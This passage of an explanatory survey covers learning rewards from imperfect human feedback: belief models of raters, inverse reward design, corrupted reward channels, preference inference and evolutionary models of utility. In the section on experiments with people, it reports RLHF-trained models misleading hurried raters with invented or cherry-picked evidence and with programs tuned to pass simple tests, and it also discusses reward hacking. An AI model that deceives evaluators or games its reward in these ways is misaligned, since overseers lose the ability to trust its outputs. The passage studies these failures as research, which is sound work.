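They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small it has to be depends on the case. If t is really 0.1 in the NumPy example, silence looks worth 0.5. A learner that knows t divides 0.5 by 0.1 and gets the correct value of 5, but a learner that assumes t = 0.2 gets 2.5 and goes back to writing long reports. If t is really 0.9, the learner chooses quiet installation whatever value of t it assumes.

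### Modelling what real raters believe

The learner needs a probability for every possible history given every possible log, and these probabilities can differ between raters. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't hold beliefs over complete histories or compute expected returns from them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that handwritten belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to read the agent's full record and expose deception.

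A more plausible rater thinks in terms of features, such as "the software works" or "the agent hid something". In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) represent a belief as a list of how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present, and the return as a weighted sum of features. The ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible history is a weighted sum of the feature lists that raters form from their observations.

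Developers don't know which features a person uses, so Lang and Forré also consider when a substitute model is enough. A substitute is enough if it has no ambiguity of its own and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the person's real model allows. This holds, for example, if a fixed linear formula translates its features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they don't test this in an experiment.

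The two requirements conflict because a richer set of features is more likely to include whatever the person cares about, but also leaves more returns that fit the same ratings. In one of the paper's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button, and the rater sees the grid only from below. The learner recovers the return if it assumes that turning or mirroring the scene makes no difference to the rater, but can't without that assumption.

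Raters' beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studied raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities, which matter when an action is wise only for a skilled agent. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, and others watched a video of it drifting and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious.

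After exclusions, each group had 46 people, and the analysis kept only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence. People who saw the crash preferred caution more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. If one video can shift ratings, a belief model fitted to raters at one time may soon be inaccurate.

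Dandekar and colleagues suggest using this effect to make beliefs more accurate, by showing raters typical behaviour from the current agent before they rate. Their simulations support this only in part. When the agent acted at random half the time, ratings that accounted for the randomness gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for ratings that assumed flawless execution. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, ratings that accounted for the randomness did worse, giving 1.5 compared with 3.1.

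### Experiments with people

Raters can also miss things because they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and gave 10 students with Python experience ten minutes to judge a program. The answers and programs came from models of about 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning.

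| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved, including in programming, where human raters' approval rose by 14.3 points and their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

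Deceptive inflation predicts this pattern, though the training rewards didn't come from these hurried evaluators. The reward model for the reading task learned from people who had no time limit. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed its two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward after finding that people mostly ran a few simple tests of their own.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closer to the model's setting by hiding facts from the rater. A shopper needed a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper had seen a simulated outcome of the decision. A larger language model played the shopper in training, and 200 people then tested the trained chatbots.

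The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
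| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second version, and might have picked the first, which left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

This remedy gives the rater more information, so it doesn't need a model of the rater's beliefs. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But hindsight can also be incomplete. In the test with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a suitable product that the chatbot had talked them out of.

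## An agent that treats its stated reward as evidence

Lang and colleagues proposed a learner that works out what raters want by modelling what the raters can see. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built an agent that similarly treats a designer's reward function as evidence about the true objective, and interprets it according to which situations the designer had in mind.

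In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has grass and dirt in mind when she writes its reward function, so she includes no penalty for lava. The robot later finds lava on the shortest route. If it takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight into it.

### What the designer's choice reveals

The reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and the weights w give the value of each feature. The true objective has weights w\*, and the designer's proxy has weights w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour on the map they design for:

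P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × the average of w\*·φ(ξ) over the paths a robot takes on the design map when it follows w̃).

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. With β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and with a large β they nearly always pick one of the best. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its prior beliefs about w\* with the likelihood of the designer's choice.

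Suppose lava has a true cost of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and crossing it saves 2. The designer chose a proxy that ignores lava over one that assigns it a cost of 10. If the design map contained no lava, both proxies would have produced the same path, so the choice provides no evidence about lava, and the probability that lava is harmful stays at 50%.

If lava lay on the shortest route of the design map, the proxy that ignores lava would have sent the robot across it. Crossing is worth 2 more than going round if lava is harmless and 8 less if it is harmful. With β = 1, a designer picks this proxy 88% of the time if lava is harmless and about 0.03% of the time if it is harmful. Given that the designer picked it, the probability that lava is harmful falls from 50% to about 1 in 2,600. The agent therefore needs to know which situations the reward function was written for.

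The calculation takes a lot of computation because the likelihoods must add up to 1 over every proxy the designer might have written, so the agent has to work out how a robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy's behaviour on the design map as β demonstrations by an expert and applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

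### Acting when the possible rewards disagree

An agent that takes its reward literally crosses the lava because crossing earns 2 more reward than going around. An agent that averages over the two possibilities expects 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 from crossing, so it goes around. A third kind of agent considers only the worst possibility.

| Probability that lava costs 10 | Expected gain from crossing | Averaging agent | Worst-case agent |
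|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | Crosses | Crosses |
| 5% | 1.5 | Crosses | Goes round |
| 20% | 0.0 | Indifferent | Goes round |
| 50% | −3.0 | Goes round | Goes round |
| 90% | −7.0 | Goes round | Goes round |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over reward functions is the same as planning with one average function. At even odds, the averaging agent treats lava exactly like terrain that certainly costs 5. To make the agent respond to its uncertainty, they have it draw a sample of possible weights w₁, w₂, … from its beliefs and choose the path with the best worst case:

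maximise over ξ: the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

This agent's caution depends on the sample size. If lava has a 10% chance of being harmful, a sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one case where it is harmful, and a sample of fifty has a 99.5% chance.

In their tests, taking the minimum separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it once for the whole path. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains, each independently harmful with probability one half. Taking the minimum once selects a single set of weights, so it covers all three dangers only if at least one of the ten samples makes every terrain harmful, which happens 74% of the time. Taking it at each step requires only that each terrain is harmful in at least one sample, which happens 99.7% of the time.

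The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. If going round always counts as 0, crossing the lava is worth 2 or −8, so the agent goes round to avoid the −8. If crossing always counts as 0, going round is worth −2 or 8, so the agent crosses to avoid the −2, even though the rule is meant to make it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features from the design map as the reference point, which makes the agent prefer paths like those the designer expected. They think the best reference point will vary with the situation.

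Caution can also lose reward. If an unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to give a reward of −10 or +20, crossing it has an expected gain of 7, but the worst-case agent still goes around it. The paper acknowledges that such a robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often the robot's path touched lava.

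In the simplest test, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the design map gave no evidence about the weight on lava. In another test, the robot had two sensors that agreed on the design map, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The agent that inferred the true reward touched lava less often than the literal agent in both tests. In the second, it preferred targets that both sensors registered as targets.

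A harder version had no indicator for lava. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of these three terrains, the results resembled those of the simpler tests. When they instead used a classifier to label every square as grass, dirt or target, all the methods did considerably worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

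These experiments support the method when unfamiliar terrain also looks unfamiliar to the agent. They don't test the method's model of the designer, because no human designers took part. The researchers chose the proxies at random or set them by hand.

### Rewards that may be false

Alice's robot has a single reward function and knows where it came from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* considers an agent that receives a reward in every state it visits, some of which may be false. For example, a household robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the state is *corrupt* if the two differ.

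When any true reward can go with any observed reward, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. This is the paper's no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs any world with a mirror world in which a state truly worth r is worth 1 − r, and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot therefore has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the shower's reward.

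The agent therefore needs some assumption about corruption. Suppose certain states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. Suppose also the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. One might expect an agent to do well in such a world if it uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximises its expected true reward.

An agent that treats its stated reward as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible. With n states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret per step can be 1 − 1/n, the same as for an agent that maximises the observed reward. For 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Once the agent has visited every state, it settles in the one it expects to be best. In some world that fits its observations, this state is corrupt and nearly worthless. The agent never finds out, because each state provides evidence only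 about its own reward.

This is a worst-case result. By definition, the agent's policy has the highest expected true reward under its own beliefs, so an agent with roughly correct beliefs about corruption would usually do much better than the theorem suggests. But aiming at the true reward doesn't protect the agent if those beliefs are wrong.

### Feedback about a state from other states

The robot can do better if it can learn about the shower from somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. The paper proves that the agent can learn the true reward function if it can get feedback about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. The regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time.

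The proof uses a majority vote. If at most two rooms are corrupt and the robot can ask about the shower from five rooms, at least three of the answers are correct, so the majority is right. The robot visits the rooms by wandering at random, which can take a very long time. With 100 states, four actions and an average of ten steps between the two states furthest apart, the proof's upper bound on the expected number of steps to success is about 4 × 10¹⁹. The proof shows that the evidence is sufficient, but a practical agent would need a faster way to collect it.

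The vote also works only if corruption depends on where the agent is, rather than on what it asks about. A short circuit in the shower doesn't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen, but a person who is mistaken about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room.

According to the paper, careful human evaluations in a laboratory and stories about what people value could realistically meet the condition. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, because each action mainly reveals the value of nearby states. If the robot misperceives the supervisor's actions in one state, it may conclude that the supervisor wants to stay there and never receive evidence that it is wrong.

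### Random choice among high rewards

If feedback from elsewhere isn't available, the paper suggests a form of quantilizing. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The bound for this agent depends on the number of corrupt states, whereas Taylor's general bound for quantilizers compares costs with those of a base distribution.

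Say there are N states. If high rewards are common enough that at least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)N). Any other state above the threshold is truly worth at least δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

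The regret is at most 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, 0.19 if one in a hundred is, and 0.36 if one in 25 is.

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value.

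| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents had similar observed rewards but much higher true rewards, especially when there were several goal tiles. Their results varied greatly between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

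The bound doesn't apply to these grids, because the proof assumes that high rewards are common and most tiles are nearly worthless. This matters most with a single goal tile. At the theoretically best threshold of 0.8, the agent got a true reward of only 0.05, whereas the bound would guarantee 0.64 if the assumption held.

### What the agent has to assume

An agent that infers its objective can be confidently wrong if the true reward isn't among the possibilities it considers. Suppose lava really costs 10, but the agent considers only costs of 0 and 1. Both the averaging agent and the worst-case agent then cross, because even the worst case they consider leaves a gain of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation, because it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the robot perceived terrain as amounts of red, green and blue,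 probably no weighted sum of the three would give every terrain its true value.

One reply is to consider a much wider range of reward functions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn a probability distribution over the long-term value of each action from an expert's demonstrations. The method then derives the distribution over rewards from these values, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every possible reward function. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games.

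The method trains its uncertainty estimates only on situations it has data for. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding situations that the expert didn't demonstrate. An agent that encounters lava for the first time may still misjudge how uncertain it should be.

The agent's model of the designer can also be wrong. In the example where the design map contains lava, β = 1 made the agent almost certain that lava was harmless. With β = 0.1, which describes a much more careless designer, the probability of harm falls only from 50% to 36%, and the averaging agent still goes around the lava. If Alice is careless but the agent assumes she is careful, it mistakes her oversight for evidence that lava is safe to cross.

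A single β also can't represent systematic errors, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such errors, and tests with real designers, to future work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds that inverse reward design assumes the proxy already produces near-optimal behaviour, at least where the designer intended it to be used. The paper's own repair method drops this assumption. It requests comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and a reference policy's. When the proxy ranks two examples wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse one's score over raising the better one's.

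This method matched or beat every tested alternative on simulated traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks from existing reward-hacking benchmarks. A simulated person whose choices followed the true reward provided the comparisons, so the model of the person had hardly any error in these tests. In the glucose task, optimising the repaired reward for too long made the results worse.

### Separating goals from irrationality

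A more fundamental objection applies to any method that infers goals from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. For someone who always walks round lava, at least four combinations fit equally well:

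| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Avoiding lava | Takes the best actions for this goal |
| Touching lava | Takes the worst actions for this goal |
| Nothing | Follows the same policy whatever the goal |
| Doing exactly what they do in each situation | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

If the observer knew that the person was perfectly rational, the observer could work out the person's values, up to differences of scale, by watching them in enough different environments. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't rule out any of the four explanations, even by perfectly predicting what the person would do in every situation.

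When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can construct either of the last two explanations from the policy alone. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of both the goal and the planner.

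They also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones because it has to record human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine and why the effect is larger for chocolate. They present this as a conjecture, and the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it. That result does assume a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

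Inverse reward design has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both β and w\* leaves its likelihood unchanged. A designer who wants the robot to reach the target and chooses rewards well would write the same reward function as one who wants the opposite and reliably chooses badly. The method's assumption that β is positive rules out the second designer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and accept that these may be enough. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these, combined with plenty of data, could determine the rest.

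The assumption that designers do better than chance is hard to dispute, so complete reversal is a minor worry in practice. Partial ambiguities are more troublesome. A driver who speeds may enjoy going fast or may underestimate the danger, and assuming that drivers do better than chance doesn't settle which. An agent that guesses wrong may help the driver speed or prevent something the driver values.

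### Asking during deployment

The agent can resolve some of this uncertainty by asking. In the lava example, an agent that gets a truthful answer before choosing its route crosses only if lava is harmless. The table compares this agent with an averaging agent that can't ask.

| Probability that lava costs 10 | Expected gain without asking | Expected gain with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
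| 1% | 1.90 | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The answer is most useful at 20%, where the agent is undecided. An agent that wrongly believes lava is almost certainly harmless has little reason to ask, so being able to ask questions doesn't fully make up for a bad prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design* tested such questions on small grid maps, where a simulated designer repeatedly picked the best of five candidate reward functions. While the true reward was still uncertain, a cautious planner earned less than an averaging one. Both came close to the best possible result after about 30 updates to the agent's beliefs.

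Questions help more if the agent knows which parts of its instructions are unreliable. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but give little thought to how close the cup comes to people. A robot that trusts the whole demonstration starts with a false belief about people and has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

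The robot sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the true reward. It can also tell the person which neglected feature to pay attention to.

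In simulations, the corrected starting beliefs improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard questioning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the hints each improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

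Additional hints can make the robot perform worse. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. In the human study, Merker and colleagues also gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show how well people can help a robot that has sorted them wrongly. The robot must also start with a list of candidate features, and it can't ask about lava if nothing on the list would distinguish lava from dirt.

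## Why evolution gave animals goals other than offspring

Natural selection favours animals with higher *fitness*, meaning those that leave more surviving offspring. Yet people and other animals want food, warmth and status for their own sake, not only as a means to having offspring. People even give up offspring to get more of these things. As an example, Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell.

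Here natural selection is the designer, fitness is the true objective, and the agent's objective is its *utility function*, which scores outcomes and actions by how much the agent wants them. In most of the earlier cases, a difference between the two objectives was a flaw to correct or contain. Two models from evolutionary economics explain how such a difference can help an agent that knows too little about its world. Both identify the best utility function, meaning the one whose owners would eventually outnumber everyone else.

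### A meal to accept or refuse

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an agent that makes a single choice, whether to accept or reject an option such as a meal. The agent succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, so no fixed response is always right.

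The agent can't see p and q, but it receives a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q. A signal might be a predator's tracks near the food, or signs of a coming drought. The agent uses a rule φ to turn each signal into an estimated probability, but it must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable than the other.

Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting the option adds y in either case, so a positive y means that the agent enjoys eating for its own sake. Let δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q) be the agent's estimate of how much eating improves its chances, and let Δ = p − q be the true improvement. The agent eats if y + δ is positive, so it is undecided when δ = −y. The best y satisfies

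E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

At the best y, eating and not eating are equally good on average when the agent is undecided. If eating were better on those occasions, a slightly larger y would raise the agent's success rate by tipping it into eating, and if eating were worse, a slightly smaller y would help. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true improvement never falls, on average, as the agent's estimate rises. Selection can therefore reach the best y through small mutations that make animals like food a little more or a little less.

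An agent with y = 0 cares only about success. Caring only about success is best for an agent that reads its signals perfectly, and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that it is *generically* best only for such an agent. An imperfect reader's errors could happen to cancel out when it is undecided, but almost any small change in the environment would stop them from cancelling.

The agent does not need perfect estimates to choose correctly. It only compares the two estimates, so if equal signals always mean equal chances, any increasing rule φ leads to the right choice. A taste for food is useful when the agent's errors about eating differ from its errors about not eating.

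Suppose that not eating has a fixed 1/3 chance of success, while the chance of success from eating is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent sees the chance for eating exactly, but its signal about not eating is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the two signals, taken at face value, suggest that eating improves the chance of success by δ, the true improvement averages 1/6 + δ/2. Eating therefore helps on average whenever δ is above −1/3, so the best y is 1/3.

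| Utility of eating, y | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1/3 | 52.5% |
| 2/3 | 51.2% |
| 1 (always eats) | 50.0% |

An agent that knew the true chance of success from not eating would succeed 55.6% of the time. Enjoying food therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost to the bad signal.

Selection could do better still by building in the correct belief, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is far harder than adjusting a desire. An animal that treated sex purely as a means to offspring would have to know that a random encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and how this varies with health and age. People also can't learn by trial and error in one lifetime which nutrients produce healthy babies. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that people don't use one rule for every signal, but their argument requires only that people have far fewer rules than kinds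 of situation.

### Why average errors are a poor guide

The utility of an action needn't reflect how valuable the action is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship.

The utility also does not correct the agent's average error. Suppose the true improvement from eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the agent's estimate and is usually around 0.6. The true improvement is then usually around 0.4, so the agent tends to overrate eating. Yet the best y is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes the agent eat even more. The overestimates do no harm, because eating is the right choice in those cases anyway. The harmful errors occur when, for example, the agent's estimate is −0.1 and the true improvement is +0.05, because without y the agent would wrongly refuse to eat.

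If the true improvement averaged 0.1 + 0.05δ instead, the agent's estimate would contain very little information, and the best y would be 2. Since δ can't fall below −1, this agent would eat regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels compare such cases to blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have a good reason to put it off.

They explain some fears in a similar way. If a swamp's snakes kill one visitor in 1,000 on each trip and the rest notice nothing, someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 trips. A poisonous mushroom that kills two in 1,000 of those who eat it, but makes the others ill, is a smaller long-term risk because the survivors stop eating it. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance can therefore be worth having, even though the mushroom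 is more dangerous per encounter.

### A steak on the table and a steak to hunt

A taste for steak affects both whether people eat a steak in front of them and whether they go hunting for one. Their beliefs may be much more reliable when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat. Hunters can observe game and hunting conditions, which change quickly. The risk of famine changes slowly, and several years of plenty may wrongly suggest that it has gone. If steak has a low utility, people pass up food they should eat, but if it has a high utility, they go hunting when it is too dangerous.

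In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an agent can accept or refuse a steak on the table in one situation and a hunt in another. Not eating succeeds half the time in both, and the agent's signal about it is noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent sees the exact chance that accepting will succeed, which is spread evenly between 3/8 and 3/4 for steaks and between 1/8 and 1 for hunts. Both average 9/16, but hunts vary more, so the agent learns more from seeing how good a particular hunt is.

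| Extra utility of accepting over refusing | Success with a steak on the table | Success with a steak to hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| 1/8 | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| 3/8 | 56.6% | 59.2% |

The best push is 3/8 for the steak on the table and 1/8 for the hunt. If the situations are equally common and selection can adjust only the utility of steak, the best single value for both is about 0.27. But an agent can smell a steak on the table, so selection can also attach a utility to leaving it uneaten. With +1/8 for eating steak and −1/4 for leaving an available steak uneaten, the push is 1/8 for the hunt and 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 at the table, which is the best push in each situation. In this example, the average gain over using a single value is only about 0.3 percentage points.

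This agent now feels worse sitting beside an uneaten steak than having no steak at all, which is a fair description of temptation. This may explain why people put the cashews away before dinner, or why someone who is certain to keep to a diet still avoids steakhouses. A simple preference for immediate rewards would not explain avoiding steakhouses, because the dieter would have refused the steak anyway.

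The push is often stronger where the agent's information is worse, but Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case where the agent needs a push only in the situation it knows more about. So although the model gives a reason for unchosen options to affect utility, predicting the direction of the effect requires details about ancestral environments that nobody has measured.

### Inherited and local information

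Rayo and Robson's agent correctly interprets everything it sees, but it lacks information that only many generations of selection could accumulate. They describe selection as a principal called Nature that uses one signal, s, to shape the agent's utility function. The agent then learns another signal, t, and acts. For example, s might reflect that fatty food is a vital source of energy, which stayed true long enough for selection to act on it, and t might be where the prey is today.

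Fitness F(x, σ) depends on the individual's action x and on an unknown state of the world σ. The goal is for the individual to choose x\*(s, t), the action with the highest expected fitness given the signals s and t.

Two simple solutions would work in principle. If individuals were born knowing s, they could just maximise fitness. Or if utility could depend on every detail of t, it could be 1 for the best action and 0 for any other, and the individual would act like an automaton. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic. For instance, people aren't born knowing whose immune system would combine well with theirs, though partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to them. And an inborn list of responses to every local circumstance would be immensely long. Rayo and Robson therefore assume that the individual doesn't know s and that utility can't depend on t.

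Their theorem states that, under certain conditions, the utility function

U = F(x, σ) + α(x, s)

makes the individual choose x\*(s, t) for every s and t. The extra term α depends only on the action and on s. With it, the individual does as well as someone who knows both signals.

For a single action, the proof also shows how to construct α. Let M(x, t) be the expected fitness gained from slightly more of x, as judged from t alone. The individual stops where M(x, t) plus the slope of α is zero. For any action x, let t(x, s) be the local signal that would make x the best choice given s. This signal is unique because the best amount of the action always rises with the local signal. The proof sets the slope of α at x to −M(x, t(x, s)). At x\*(s, t), the best action given s and t, the two terms cancel. Below x\*(s, t), t(x, s) is lower than the actual t, so M(x, t) outweighs the slope of α and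 the individual wants more. Above it, t(x, s) is higher than the actual t, so the individual wants less.

### A worked example

Say an animal has to decide how much fat to store before winter. The ideal amount is σ, and an animal that stores x has fitness −(x − σ)². Its only information about σ comes from two signals, one inherited and one local. Each signal equals σ plus an independent, normally distributed error, with variance v_s for the inherited signal and v_t for the local one.

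The best estimate gives each signal a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. So

x\* = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/v_s)/(1/v_s + 1/v_t).

Judged from t alone, σ averages t, so M(x, t) = −2(x − t). Solving x = λs + (1 − λ)t for t gives t(x, s) = (x − λs)/(1 − λ). The slope of α is therefore

2(x − (x − λs)/(1 − λ)) = −2(x − s) × λ/(1 − λ),

and integrating over x gives

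U = −(x − σ)² − (λ/(1 − λ)) × (x − s)².

With v_s = 1 and v_t = 3, λ is 3/4 and the extra term is −3(x − s)². If the inherited signal is 10 and the local signal is 14, the animal maximises −(x − 14)² − 3(x − 10)², apart from a constant. This is highest at x = (14 + 3 × 10)/4 = 11, which is also the best action given both signals.

| What the animal cares about | Amount it stores | Expected fitness, given both signals |
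|---|---|---|
| Fitness alone | 14 | −9.75 |
| Being close to 10, and nothing else | 10 | −1.75 |
| Fitness plus the extra term | 11 | −0.75 |

The signals usually differ by less than this. The three animals' expected fitness, averaged over all possible signals, is −3, −1 and −0.75. The animal that cares only about fitness does worst because it lacks what selection built into the other two.

The third animal still responds to t, storing one more unit for every four-unit rise. If the inherited signal were less precise, the extra term would be smaller and the animal would respond more to local conditions.

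The strength of an inherited desire or fear therefore depends on how precise the inherited information is compared with what the individual can learn. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous in total because hikers encounter so many. People seldom have good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, but they often have good reason to cross a river, and whether a crossing is safe depends on the spot.

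In this example, inherited information moves the individual's choice from 14 to 11, however the utility function is split into "fitness" and "other" terms. The theorem doesn't determine how much people care about offspring compared with food, because fitness itself depends on the action, so the same utility function can be split in different ways.

### The felt cost of effort

In another example, x is effort, each unit of effort earns σ, and effort has a fitness cost c(x). Fitness is σx − c(x). If the expected value of σ is t given the local signal alone and λs + (1 − λ)t given both signals, an optimal utility function is

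U = σx − c(x)/(1 − λ) + λsx/(1 − λ).

The felt cost of effort is now c(x)/(1 − λ), so it varies with the task even when the fitness cost doesn't. It is twice the fitness cost for a task with λ = 1/2 and four times for one with λ = 3/4. The last term offsets some or all of this by making effort rewarding in itself.

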